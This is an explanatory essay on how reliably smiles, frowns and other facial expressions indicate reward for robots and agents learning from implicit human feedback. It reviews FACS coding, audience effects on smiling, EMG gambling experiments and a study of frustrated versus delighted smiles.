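# How reliably do facial expressions signal reward?

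## From an agent's action to a facial expression and back to a reward

People commonly take facial expressions, such as smiles, frowns and grimaces, as signs of what someone feels. A robot or computer program that learns from people can also use them as evidence of whether its last action was good. This evidence is often ambiguous. Suppose a household robot drops a cup and the person watching smiles. If the robot treats every smile as praise, it will count dropping the cup as a good action and may do it again.

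In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of how people react to robot errors outside the laboratory, people reacted to 97.67% of the errors. Smiling was among the most common reactions, along with talking, leaning in for a better view and physically helping the robot. Someone who smiles at a mistake may find it funny, or may be annoyed and making the best of it, and an observer cannot tell which from the smile alone.

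### Reward, policy and feedback

An agent is a robot or program that observes its situation, acts, and then observes what has changed. Its reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person it serves, such as +1 for a cup on the table and -1 for a broken cup. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation the agent might meet. The agent learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

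Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem, does not aim at the next reward alone. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of a sum over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a cup that reaches the table three steps from now adds 0.729 to the sum instead of 1.

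A program can read its reward from the score in a video game, but there is no score to read in a kitchen. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) formalize this problem in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, then describe a system that learns from recorded faces. The person has a reward function that the agent cannot see. The agent receives only a stream of observations, and the probability of each one depends on both the agent's actions and the hidden reward function. The agent has to infer the reward from these observations.

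The obvious remedy is to ask the observer (the person who watches or uses the agent) for explicit feedback, which is a judgement given on purpose. The observer can press a button marked "good" or "bad", give a rating, or say "not there, on the table". This feedback is comparatively clear, but someone has to keep giving it, and most people who own an agent such as a robot vacuum are busy with other things.

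Implicit feedback is the information in reactions that people don't intend as instruction, such as a wince, a nod or a laugh. Cui and colleagues point out that people already scowl at robot vacuums and raise their eyebrows at cruise control, whether or not the machine can learn from it. Such reactions are plentiful and require no effort from the observer. They also continue after the robot has left the factory, so an agent that could use them might keep learning for as long as someone owned it. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a paper on training agents with human feedback, cites this potential for continued learning as the reason to use natural reactions rather than buttons.

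Researchers distinguish explicit from implicit feedback in different ways. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey, classifies feedback as explicit if it comes through an interface and implicit if it comes from the person's emotions or speech. By that rule, a teacher's smile at a robot is implicit even when the teacher smiles in order to train it. Cui and colleagues classify feedback by intention instead, which is the better rule for judging how far to trust a face. A smile put on for the robot serves the same purpose as pressing a button, so how dependably people produce such smiles tells us little about the smiles of an observer who is not trying to teach.

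The same researchers concede that implicit feedback will typically carry less information per unit of time than explicit feedback, and may be harder to interpret. Its abundance compensates for this only if the errors are random and average out over many reactions. If an observer regularly smiles at dropped cups, recording a thousand smiles instead of ten will reinforce the agent's error.

### Five stages and four links

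Between the robot's action and a number that it can learn from lies a chain:

**event → felt state → visible expression → reading → reward estimate**

When the cup falls, the observer feels something and their face moves. A reader, either a person or a program, interprets the movement, and the agent turns that interpretation into an estimate of reward. The most important property of the observer's feeling here is its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Valence is the closest thing in the observer's mind to a reward, though the two can differ.

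Each of the four links can fail:

- Event to felt state: the observer may enjoy a bad outcome, since a falling cup can be funny even to the person who has to replace it.
- Felt state to expression: the same feeling may move one face a great deal and another hardly at all, and *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) reports noticeable differences of this sort among people teaching a robot.
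- Expression to reading: the reader may mistake the movement, and where a program sorts faces into positive and negative, as in the *DQN-TAMER* demonstration, one such mistake turns praise into blame.
- Reading to reward estimate: the agent may credit a correctly read smile to the wrong action, because reactions can come late, can come early when the observer sees the outcome approaching, or can concern something else in the room.

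If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Improving one link does not improve the others. With the dropped cup, the observer may have felt real amusement, shown it plainly, and had it read correctly by a good camera. The error arose at the first link, so a better camera would only make the robot more confident in its mistake. Likewise, near-perfect accuracy at detecting smiles does not show how often those smiles followed good outcomes, which has to be measured separately.

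The links can also vary between observers. According to *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), no two participants in an earlier study with a grocery-unpacking robot reacted in the same way to the same error. An agent that has learned to interpret one person's face may therefore have to learn again for the next person.

### Describing a movement and naming an emotion

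Counting facial expressions requires a way to record them without assuming what they mean. The standard method is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, building on work by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö. FACS breaks expressions down into action units (AUs), numbered movements that a trained coder can see on video. Each AU corresponds to the contraction of a particular muscle or group of muscles. Coders train for many weeks, but even then agreement between experts on a single AU only approaches .80, where 1 would be perfect.

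Three action units come up often in work on smiles and frowns. AU12 pulls up the corners of the lips. AU6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. AU4 lowers the brows and draws them together. AU12 and AU6 together make a Duchenne smile, which many psychologists have taken to be the mark of real enjoyment. In everyday English, "frown" can mean either lowered brows (AU4), as when a person is concentrating, or a downturned mouth (AU15).

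FACS describes movements and is silent about their causes. A coder writes "AU12" for the smile of a bride and for the smile of the person looking at the broken cup. The step from "AU12" to "happy" is an inference, and a catalogue of proposed emotional expressions shows how much room it leaves. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a long review of the evidence on faces and emotions, reprint one such catalogue, and the three action units recur all over it:

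| Action unit | Visible movement | Main muscle | States whose proposed expression includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | Brows lowered and drawn together | Corrugator supercilii | Anger, confusion, fear, pain, sadness |
| AU6 | Cheeks raised | Orbicularis oculi | Amusement, coyness, happiness, pain, sadness |
| AU12 | Lip corners pulled up | Zygomaticus major | Amusement, contentment, coyness, embarrassment, happiness, interest |

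This catalogue comes from researchers who think that emotions have characteristic expressions. Even on their account, raised cheeks appear in expressions of both happiness and pain. The full combinations differ, so the whole face is more informative than a single AU. An agent that treats AU12 as approval and AU4 as disapproval therefore uses much less information than the theory describes.

Barrett and colleagues recommend calling a smile a "smile" rather than an "expression of happiness" unless the movement passes four tests. It must regularly accompany the emotion, it must not also accompany other states, both findings must hold across studies and populations, and there must be independent evidence that the person is in the emotional state in question. The last test is the hardest because no bodily or neural measurement yet identifies an emotion reliably enough to check the face against.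 Most experimenters therefore ask participants what they felt or rely on their own judgement of what emotion a film clip or photograph should provoke.

When a program labels a face "happy", the label is a guess at what caused the movements it detected, but software tends to present it as a measurement.

### Two ways of counting smiles

The first two of those tests, reliability and specificity, are easy to confuse, but the difference matters a lot for a learning agent. Reliability is how regularly a given expression accompanies a given state. Specificity is how exclusively the expression accompanies that state. As an invented example, with successful actions standing in for the state, suppose a robot performs 100 actions in front of an observer and 50 of them succeed. The observer smiles at 40 of the successes and 30 of the failures.

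| | Smile | No smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Failure | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In the top row, the observer smiles after 40 of 50 successes, or 80%. Barrett and colleagues adopt a convention that treats rates between 70% and 90% as strong evidence for a link between a state and an expression, so from this row alone, the smile looks like a strong signal of success.

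The agent sees a smile and has to judge whether it succeeded, so the relevant numbers are in the first column. Of the 70 smiles, 40 follow a success, which is 57%. Without seeing the face, the agent could have estimated its chance of success at 50%, so the smile improves its guess by seven percentage points. A learning agent needs this 57% figure, which psychologists call a reverse inference, from expression to state, rather than the 80% figure, which they call a forward inference, from state to expression.

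With this observer, a straight face is more informative than a smile, so an agent that learned only from smiles would miss the more useful evidence. Of the 30 actions that drew a straight face, only 10 succeeded, so a straight face lowers the estimated chance of success from 50% to 33%.

Statistics textbooks use "specificity" more narrowly, for the share of failures at which the observer does not smile, which in the example is 20 out of 50, or 40%. That number depends only on the observer's habits, while the 57% of smiles that mark a success also depends on how often the robot succeeds. If the observer still smiles at 80% of successes and 60% of failures but the robot succeeds 90 times in 100, there are 72 smiles at successes and 6 at failures, so 92% of smiles mark a success. If the robot succeeds only 10 times in 100, the counts are 8 and 54, and the share falls to 13%. This is a problem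 for training a robot from scratch on smiles, because a beginner fails most of the time, so a smile is more likely than not to mark a failure.

The counts are invented, but a broadly similar pattern has been observed. Cui and colleagues recorded people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined the viewers' pay. Smiles made up a large share of all the reactions and did not correlate strongly with either good or bad events.

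They could look at both rows because they had set the rewards themselves and knew which events were good. Emotion research seldom provides both. Most of the studies that Barrett and colleagues reviewed record how often an expression appears when the expected emotion is present, but not how often it appears when the emotion is absent. These studies partly fill in the top row of the table and leave the bottom row blank, so nobody can calculate the figure the agent needs.

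## How often a felt emotion produces the expected expression

Psychologists have spent decades trying to measure how often a felt emotion produces the expected facial expression. They still disagree about the answer, partly because they have different views of what facial expressions are for.

### Expressions of emotion or tools for influence

The best-known account is basic emotion theory, developed mostly by Paul Ekman, who also co-developed FACS. Its classic form has six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. An event sets off one of them, and the emotion sets off a built-in program that moves the face in the same characteristic way in people everywhere. Real faces vary around this prototype. *When You're Smiling*, a paper on posed expressions, says supporters of the theory attribute the variation to things other than the emotion itself, such as display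 rules. These are learned habits of masking, toning down or exaggerating an expression to suit the company, as when a child smiles at an aunt who gave her a dull present.

Most emotion researchers still believe that certain facial displays are universal expressions of emotion. *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence* (Crivelli and Fridlund, 2018) cites a poll of hundreds of prominent researchers in the field, 80% of whom agreed with this view.

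Crivelli and Fridlund themselves think the majority is wrong. They argue that a facial display is a tool for changing what someone else does, not an expression of any inner state. It works by signalling what the displayer is likely to do next. They call this the behavioral ecology view because it borrows from biologists' work on animal signals. On this view, a scowl is a way to make someone back down, whether or not the person scowling feels angry.

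| Face | What it expresses, in basic emotion theory | What it is for, in the behavioral ecology view |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Happiness | Getting the other to play or be friendly |
| Scowl | Anger | Getting the other to submit |
| Pout | Sadness | Getting help or protection |
| Scrunched nose | Disgust | Rejecting the way the interaction is going |
| Neutral | Suppressed emotion, or none | Leading the interaction nowhere |

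Crivelli and Fridlund add that the right-hand column only gives examples, since how people use a display depends on who they are, their history together and the setting.

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a person alone with a machine. If faces express emotions and display rules distort those expressions, the signal should be clearest when the person is alone, because there is no audience to adjust the expression for. Fridlund (1991), in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, notes that psychologists usually regarded solitary faces as the purest expressions of emotion for this reason. On this account, an owner's face would give a robot vacuum more information when no guests were there.

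If people use facial expressions as social tools, the expression we should predict depends on how the person treats the machine. Crivelli and Fridlund note that people make faces at computers that crash and soda machines that keep their change. In their view, people who are alone still treat whatever is salient as a social partner. Crivelli and Fridlund expect displays towards objects to be less varied and less sustained than displays towards people, because objects don't respond, though they make an exception for computers that demand constant visual attention. An owner who talks to the vacuum like a pet might therefore scowl at it more than one who thinks of it as an appliance, even if both are equally annoyed about the carpet.

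Facial expressions could still be useful to a learning agent under the behavioral ecology view. A scowl meant to make a robot stop is closer to an instruction than to an involuntary sign of feeling. An agent could also learn which expressions go with which outcomes without inferring what the person feels. In one project that Crivelli and Fridlund describe, people taught a robot the names of objects while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers labelled each clip by whether the robot had succeeded or failed, not by emotion. Their system then told successes from failures about as accurately as the average human judge.

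Both accounts are hard to refute. Crivelli and Fridlund complain that basic emotion theorists can use display rules to explain why any expected expression fails to appear. But their own view has a similar problem, because any expression that appears in private can be attributed to an imagined audience unless an experimenter controls whom the person has in mind.

### Rates and correlations

When people in urban cultures are angry, they scowl, or make some of the movements of a scowl, only about 35% of the time, according to *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a popular article that draws on meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies). In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues set the threshold for strong evidence of a link between an emotion and an expression at 70%, twice that rate.

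People's expressions vary a good deal even when they are trying to show an emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* is an analysis of photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only their portrayals of fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific. Because the expressions were posed, they show what actors think an emotion looks like rather than how feeling it changes a face. Display rules are unlikely to explain the variation, though, since the actors were trying to make the emotion visible.

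Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) made the most systematic attempt at an overall figure in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions*, which reports three meta-analyses on the six classic emotions. In studies that used FACS to look for the full predicted expression, the average effect size for co-occurrence was .13. It rose to .23 when they included partial expressions and other coding systems. In the third analysis, the average correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of the expression was .30. The association was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signals.

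In *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) interpret the same numbers in the opposite way, as evidence of an effect that is large by the standards of the field. They point out that the association is as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the meta-analytic effects previously reported in personality and social psychology.

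Both sides can be right about the size, because a correlation of .30 is good evidence that feelings and faces are connected but a poor basis for reading a single face. Suppose an agent sees two smiles and guesses that the broader one goes with the stronger happiness. If feelings and expressions jointly follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 makes this guess right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The strength of the feeling accounts for only 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression (0.30² = 0.09).

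In their reply, Witkower and colleagues also object that the main analyses left out designs that compare the same person's feelings and expressions across occasions, and that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. They expect that including these studies would have made the effects even larger. This seems plausible for the same-person designs, because comparisons between people mix differences in feeling with differences in how much their faces move. A household robot can avoid this problem by comparing its owner's face on different days. The .30 may therefore understate how much the robot could learn from its owner.

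### The effect of an audience

If the strength of people's feelings doesn't explain most of the variation in their expressions, the obvious candidate is the company they are in. The classic evidence comes from a bowling alley, where bowlers are facing the pins when they find out how they did and turn to face their friends a moment later.

Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston of Cornell University observed 1,793 bowling throws for *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979). Bowlers often smiled when they were looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second set of 166 throws, bowlers rarely smiled while facing the pins and often smiled while facing their friends. *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account of the work, gives the rates after a strike or spare as 4% facing the pins and 42% after turning round. A camera above the pins would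 therefore have recorded few smiles even after good throws. Because both rates cover only good throws, they don't show how well a smile distinguishes a good throw from other throws.

Kraut and Johnston also coded 3,726 faces at a hockey game, where fans smiled both when they were socially involved and after events that favoured their team, which suggests that outcomes matter too. Among 663 pedestrians, smiling was far more common in those having a conversation, while pleasant weather went with only a small increase. Kraut and Johnston concluded that smiling is strongly associated with social motivation and erratically associated with emotional experience.

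Crivelli and Fridlund describe later observations of junior and senior judo fighters in which roughly 20% of medal-match winners showed the predicted happy smile, at a moment when happiness should be at its height. Among the fighters who smiled as the match ended, engagement with the audience predicted the smile, but winning did not.

A basic emotion theorist can accept nearly all of this by saying that the bowlers felt happy while facing the pins but held back the expression until they had someone to share it with. Fridlund's 1991 experiment tested this more directly by varying whether people had company or believed they did. He showed 64 undergraduates a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a Steve Martin comedy sketch. One group came and watched alone. The other participants each brought a friend. Some of them watched with the friend beside them, some falsely believed that the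 friend was taking psychological tests down the hall, and some falsely believed that the friend was watching the same tape in another room.

Fridlund measured smiling with electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin above it. Electrodes on the cheek recorded the zygomaticus major, the muscle that produces AU12. He told participants that the electrodes on their faces and heads were recording brain waves, to keep them from becoming self-conscious about their expressions. Afterwards, participants rated how happy they had felt during the tape.

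| Viewing condition (16 people each) | Left smile muscle, log scale | Reported happiness, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no friend involved | 1.198 | 58.1 |
| Alone, friend supposedly taking tests | 1.283 | 60.8 |
| Alone, friend supposedly watching too | 1.441 | 53.6 |
| Friend in the room | 1.453 | 65.4 |

Smiling increased from the top of the table to the bottom. People who only believed a friend was watching the same tape were as alone as the first group, but they smiled as much as those with a friend beside them. Converted back from the log scale, their muscle activity was about 80% higher than the first group's on the left cheek and about 30% higher on the right. They also reported the lowest average happiness of the four groups, although the differences in happiness were not statistically significant. Across all 64 people, the viewing condition significantly predicted smiling, but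 reported happiness did not.

In Fridlund's experiment, the relationship between happiness and smiling was negligible, which few people expect. When he described the experiment to 24 undergraduates, they predicted correlations between .50 and .79 within each condition. Five graduate students who specialised in faces and emotion predicted a correlation of .94 for people watching alone.

The experiment is good evidence that an imagined audience increases smiling, but weaker evidence that happiness does not matter. Everyone watched the same pleasant tape, so nobody had much reason to feel unhappy, and each person gave a single rating for the whole 13 minutes on a scale that two people might use quite differently. *The Intensity of Facial Expression is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation* (1994) reports an experiment that varied both how social the setting was and how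 strong the emotional material was. Both affected the intensity of people's facial expressions.

How much people smile also depends on what they are looking at. Fridlund describes an earlier study in which people sat alone and watched a monkey playing, a dog playing with a flower, and an ocean scene. They said all three made them equally happy, but they smiled at the animals and hardly at all at the ocean. In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) found that people who imagined enjoying themselves smiled more if the imagined scene included other people. A program that tidies someone's files may therefore please them as much as one that tells jokes but get far fewer smiles.

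### Similar contexts around the world

The strongest recent evidence that facial expressions vary with events comes from a much larger dataset. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to classify facial expressions and the situations in which they appeared, such as weddings and sporting competitions. The dataset contained six million publicly available videos from 144 countries, according to Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021). Each of the 16 kinds of expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world.

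The link Cowen and colleagues found between facial expressions and situations is hard to reconcile with the idea that expressions are arbitrary or purely local. An agent can use this link because the researchers found it without having to establish what anyone felt.

The 70% figure describes how far the pattern of associations is shared between regions, not the share of wedding guests who smile or the share of smiles that occur at happy events. An expression could be rare at weddings everywhere and still be reliably more common there than at funerals. The study also does not settle the argument between the two accounts, because Fridlund and Crivelli would also predict orderly links between faces and contexts. Weddings and matches are full of people to smile at, and many people in public videos know they are being filmed.

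### Smile and frown muscles during wins and losses

Most of this evidence concerns emotions in general, but what matters for a learning agent is whether the face distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Gambling experiments are useful because the experimenter sets the payoffs, as in the simulated taxi study. Researchers have used EMG to record activity in the smile muscle and the frown muscle (the corrugator) while people win and lose real money.

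Wu and Clark (2014), in *Disappointment and regret enhance corrugator reactivity in a gambling task*, had 51 people choose between two wheels on each of 112 trials. They could win or lose 70p or £2.10. They saw their own result, then what the other wheel would have given them, and then rated how pleased they were from 1 to 9.

Ratings were closely related to the money won or lost, and on the fitted line they were about five and a half points higher on the nine-point scale for winning £2.10 than for losing £2.10. Frown muscle activity also varied with the outcome, but only slightly. It was higher after the large loss than after the large win by about 4% of its baseline level. Smile muscle activity did not vary with the outcome. Faulty electrodes cannot explain this, because the same people's smile muscles responded to pleasant pictures later in the session. In the chain from event to reward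 estimate, the link from event to feeling was therefore strong, but most of the signal was lost between feeling and expression.

The frown muscle also responded to what might have been. After both results were on the screen, frowning increased with the size of the win that the person had missed, and it did so at nearly the same rate as it decreased with the money they had actually received. In rough form,

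change in frown ≈ 0.01% × (pence from the other wheel − pence received)

The equation therefore predicts that someone who wins 70p and sees that the other wheel paid £2.10 (a difference of +140) frowns more than someone who loses 70p and sees that the other wheel would have lost them £2.10 (a difference of −140). The equation fitted to the ratings gives the same reversal, so the expression matches the feeling here. The feeling depends on the comparison with the other wheel, which is not part of the reward. Similarly, an observer who has just thought of a better route may frown at a robot that took a good one.

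Facial expressions might also depend on how a reward compares with what the person expected, rather than with an alternative they missed. Reinforcement learning calls the difference between the received and expected reward the reward prediction error. If faces followed this difference, people would stop smiling at a robot that had become dependable, and the robot would register their neutral faces as a sign that it was getting worse. Wu and Clark tested whether unlikely outcomes moved the face more than likely ones, using probabilities from 25% to 75%, and found no significant effect on either muscle. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the responses to the money itself were so small that the study could easily have missed a modest effect of surprise.

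Wu, van Dijk and Clark (2014), in *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling*, found a different and more troublesome pattern. Forty-five students bet between 10p and 90p on a wheel with eight segments. One segment could pay ten times the stake, another could cost ten times the stake, and the other six paid nothing. In a near-win, the wheel stopped next to the winning segment, and in a near-loss, it stopped next to the losing one.

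| Outcome | Smile muscle, change from baseline | Frown muscle, change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Win | +7.55% | −3.98% |
| Loss | +12.34% | +5.16% |
| Near-win | +3.50% | −0.90% |
| Near-loss | +0.96% | −2.65% |
| Full miss | +0.90% | −2.35% |

The smile muscle became more active after both wins and losses, with no significant difference between them. Only the frown muscle's activity distinguished the two, by about nine percentage points. That gap is small relative to the variation among participants, at only about a third of a standard deviation. A program that relied on the smile muscle alone would have rewarded big losses as much as big wins.

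It is less clear what the cheek activity after losses meant. Electrodes on the cheek also pick up neighbouring muscles, so some of the activity may have been grimacing, which a camera could distinguish from a smile. The wheel also played applause after wins and booing after losses, and participants may have smiled because they found it funny to be booed by a computer.

Participants rated themselves less lucky after a near-win than after a full miss (4.65 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale), yet their smile muscles were more active. Wu and colleagues infer that nearly winning has some of the appeal of winning. This is a problem for an agent that reads reward from faces, because smile-muscle activity changed in the same direction as after a real win, even though the payoff was zero and the person felt unlucky.

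A more recent experiment, *Escalating frustration* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found no reliable difference in either muscle's response between winning a reward and being blocked from one. In the experiment, 32 people collected the parts of a €2 coin by responding quickly to arrows. On many rounds the program blocked them and told them that they had been too slow, however fast they had responded. Participants said that this was more frustrating the closer they had been to the coin. The smile muscle was slightly more active on average after wins, but a small proportion of the participants accounted for the difference. Eben and colleagues suspect that their sample was too small for measurements of this kind. That is reasonable, but an agent with one owner would have only that person's expressions to learn from.

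Other gambling tasks have produced clearer responses. Gentsch, Grandjean and Scherer (2015), in *Appraisals Generate Specific Configurations of Facial Muscle Movements in a Gambling Task*, recorded muscle activity at the brow, cheek and forehead in two experiments. They repeatedly found that this activity differed depending on whether the player had won, lost or broken even, starting about 600 milliseconds after the result appeared.

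With rewards other than money, smile-muscle activity may depend more on the kind of reward than on how much the person likes it. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards* describes an experiment with food and touch. Among people who had taken a placebo, smile-muscle activity tended to rise with liking, but the difference in this relationship between the drug groups was not statistically significant. Food produced about twice as much activity as touch, perhaps because eating moves the mouth.

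The presence of a partner or opponent may explain some of the disagreement about the smile muscle. Its activity did not distinguish good outcomes from bad in three tasks that people did alone, the two wheel games and the coin task. But in an earlier competition between players that Wu and Clark cite, people smiled more after wins than after losses. *Behind the Robot's Smiles and Frowns* found the same when people played a game with an android called Einstein that conveyed the result through its facial movements. Their frown muscles, probably tense at first from anticipation or concentration, relaxed during each trial, but less after a loss. A program that detected only the appearance of a frown would have missed this difference.

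Fridlund and Crivelli would predict this contrast between solitary and social games, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and none of these studies compared the same gamble with and without a partner. If the pattern holds, a robot that people treat as a partner should get more informative smiles than one they treat as an appliance.

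## Smiles during frustration

Video shows more clearly than cheek electrodes whether people smile when things go wrong. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared videos of people acting frustrated with videos of people who really were. Most of the people who were really frustrated smiled, while most of those acting did not. Hoque and Picard had already reported this result from the same recordings in *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight* (2011).

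### A web form built to fail

The actors were 15 employees of a large company. Each sat alone with a webcam and answered questions from Sam, a character shown in a still picture. Sam asked them to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and then one of their most delightful, and encouraged them to show the feeling in their face and voice.

In the second experiment, 27 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thought they were testing a web form. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen. The form did not specify a date format, then rejected the date for being in the wrong one. It also rejected any "About Me" text shorter than 500 characters, and the students could not copy their answers from one attempt to the next. They then faced three nearly unsolvable CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The form also displayed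 a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The final instruction was to look at the camera and explain why they had not finished in that time when most people had.

The students then watched a YouTube video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and told the camera a funny story from their own lives. Two were still so annoyed about the form that they did not want to tell one. Three others had realised the form was a trick, so the researchers discarded their frustration clips. This left 24 clips of frustration, 21 of delight and 27 of neutral talk.

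Close to 90% of the students smiled while explaining their trouble with the form, although they reported being very frustrated. Only about 10% of the actors smiled while showing frustration. Almost all of the students also smiled in the delighted clips, so a smile alone was very weak evidence of which state a student was in. An agent that counted any smile as approval would have recorded the broken form as a success for about nine in ten students.

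Hoque and colleagues also had five standard machine-learning programs sort the clips into frustration, delight and neutral, using measurements of the face and voice averaged over each clip. On average, the programs classified 82% of the acted clips correctly but only 42% of the students' clips. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 38% on the students' clips. In both cases, the programs had trained on other clips of the same kind. A program trained on the acted clips and tested on the students' clips might do even worse, because it would learn from the actors that frustrated people don't smile.

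The 90% figure is the share of students who smiled at some point in about half a minute of talking to a camera. It doesn't measure how many smiled while the form was rejecting their answers. The sample was 24 students at one university, so 90% is 21 or 22 people. The actors were different people in a different workplace, and they had been told to make their frustration visible, which gave them a reason not to smile.

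The students may also have been embarrassed. They now believed that nearly everyone else was better at filling in forms, and they had to explain themselves on video. In a pilot study, the researchers had noticed people laughing with embarrassment when they first had to speak to the camera. They therefore added an extra question at the start and ignored the answer, but that would not have removed any embarrassment about the form itself. A learning agent that treats smiles as signs of success would make much the same error in either case, because neither an embarrassed nor a frustrated smile after a failure indicates success.

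### How the two kinds of smile unfolded

If frustrated and delighted people both smile, an agent needs some way to tell the smiles apart. Hoque and Picard thought timing might distinguish them. They plotted the smiles of eight students during the spoken clips. In four of the plots, the delighted smile built gradually to a peak, while smiles during frustration tended to appear as spikes. Two students opened their complaint with a big smile and then hardly smiled again. One smiled in much the same way in both states. Live Science's news report on the research, *Frustrated?*, simplified the pattern to happy smiles that often build gradually and frustrated smiles that appear and fade quickly.

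To test whether a program could use such differences, Hoque and colleagues took clips from separate, silent videos of the students filling in the form or watching the baby, rather than talking about it afterwards. Many students had moved out of the camera's view, which left 34 usable smiles. Each clip began when the lips started to form a smile and ended when they returned to neutral. Software scored the smile in each frame on a scale from 0 to 100.

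| | Smiles while filling in the form | Smiles while watching the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clips | 20 | 14 |
| Mean smile intensity (standard deviation) | 47.4 (28.9) | 76.3 (17.8) |
| Mean duration in seconds (standard deviation) | 7.5 (3.6) | 13.8 (9.9) |

The smiles during the form were weaker and shorter on average, but the two groups overlapped a great deal, judging by the standard deviations. The intensity score is also ambiguous, because Hoque and Picard described it in the 2011 paper as the strength of the smile "or in other words, probability of smile". A high score may therefore mean that the software assigned a high probability to a smile being present, rather than that the smile was broad.

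The researchers cut each clip into one-second segments and calculated four numbers for each segment:

- the percentage of frames in which the smile was stronger than its average over the whole clip
- the average strength of the smile in that second
- how fast the smile was growing or fading
- the highest point in that second as a fraction of the highest point in the clip

They then trained four classifiers to label each clip as frustrated or delighted. Two were versions of a support vector machine (SVM), a program that learns a boundary between two classes of examples. The static version received the four numbers averaged over the whole clip, while the dynamic version received them for every second in order. The other two classifiers, a hidden Markov model and a hidden-state conditional random field, are designed for sequences. Each classifier labelled every clip after training on the other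 clips.

| Classifier | Reported accuracy | Correct clips out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Static SVM | 85.3% | 29 |
| Dynamic SVM | 92.3% | No whole number fits |
| Hidden Markov model | 82.4% | 28 |
| Hidden-state conditional random field | 79.4% | 27 |

The study's best-known result, 92.3% accuracy, cannot be a simple share of 34 clips, because 31 correct clips would give 91.2% and 32 would give 94.1%. The paper also reports that the dynamic SVM recognised all of the frustrated smiles and 91% of the delighted ones, but no whole number of clips out of 14 gives 91%. The discrepancy may be a harmless calculation error. The small sample is a bigger problem, because even 31 correct out of 34 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 77% to 97%.

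Timing may also have contributed little to the accuracy. The static SVM, which used almost no information about the order of events, classified 29 clips correctly, and the dynamic version got only two or three more right. Both classifiers designed for sequences did worse than the static one. Intensity alone would sort about 73% of the clips correctly, with a cut-off halfway between the two averages, if the scores roughly follow bell curves.

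The dynamic SVM's inputs also reflected how long each smile lasted. The inputs had to be of equal length, so the researchers used 128 numbers for each clip, enough for 32 seconds, and filled the unused places with zeros. A seven-second smile therefore had 100 zeros and a 14-second smile had 72. The researchers then compressed the 128 numbers to four, but this probably preserved much of the difference, because the compression keeps the directions in which the clips vary most. The classifier could therefore have done well by separating short smiles from long ones, whatever their shape.

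The form-filling task, rather than frustration itself, could have made smiles shorter, so duration may not be a good cue for frustration. People filling in a form have to go back to typing, while people watching a video of a baby laughing can keep smiling until it ends. The researchers chose the video partly because laughter is contagious, so some viewers may have been copying the baby. Everyone also saw the form before the video. Even a program that separated the clips perfectly might only have learned to distinguish people using a form from people watching a video.

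Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that testing on one clip at a time can give optimistic results. The 34 clips came from no more than 27 students, so some students must have supplied more than one. The classifier may therefore have trained on one of a student's smiles before labeling another. Reporting the best of four classifiers on the same few clips makes the headline figure even more optimistic.

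### How well people told the smiles apart

Hoque and colleagues showed the same 34 clips, without sound, to ten people who did not know the experiment's purpose. These raters labelled 84% of the delighted smiles correctly but only 54% of the frustrated ones (the paper also gives this second figure as 53% and 51%). Only one of the ten raters recognised the frustration in one clip of a frustrated student. Hoque and colleagues note that the student's smile was stronger than the smile in a delighted clip printed beside it.

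Raters correctly identified slightly more than 50% of the frustrated smiles, a little better than they would have done by tossing a coin. The researchers describe this as below chance because they used a baseline of 59%, the share of clips that showed frustration (20 of 34). That baseline is right for a rater who randomly answers "frustrated" 59% of the time, which is an unusual definition of chance.

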